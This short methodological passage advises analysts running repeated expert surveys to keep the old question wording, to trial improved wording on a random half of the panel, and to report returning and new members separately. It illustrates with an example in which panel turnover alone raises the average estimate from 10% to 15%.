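Analysts should repeat the old wording in the new survey, even if they have since thought of something better. They can give a random half of the panel the improved version and compare the answers. They should also report returning and new members' answers separately. Suppose ten experts gave an average of 10% last year, and five of them have since left. If the five who remain averaged 5% in both years and five newcomers average 25%, the panel's average rises to 15% only because its membership changed.
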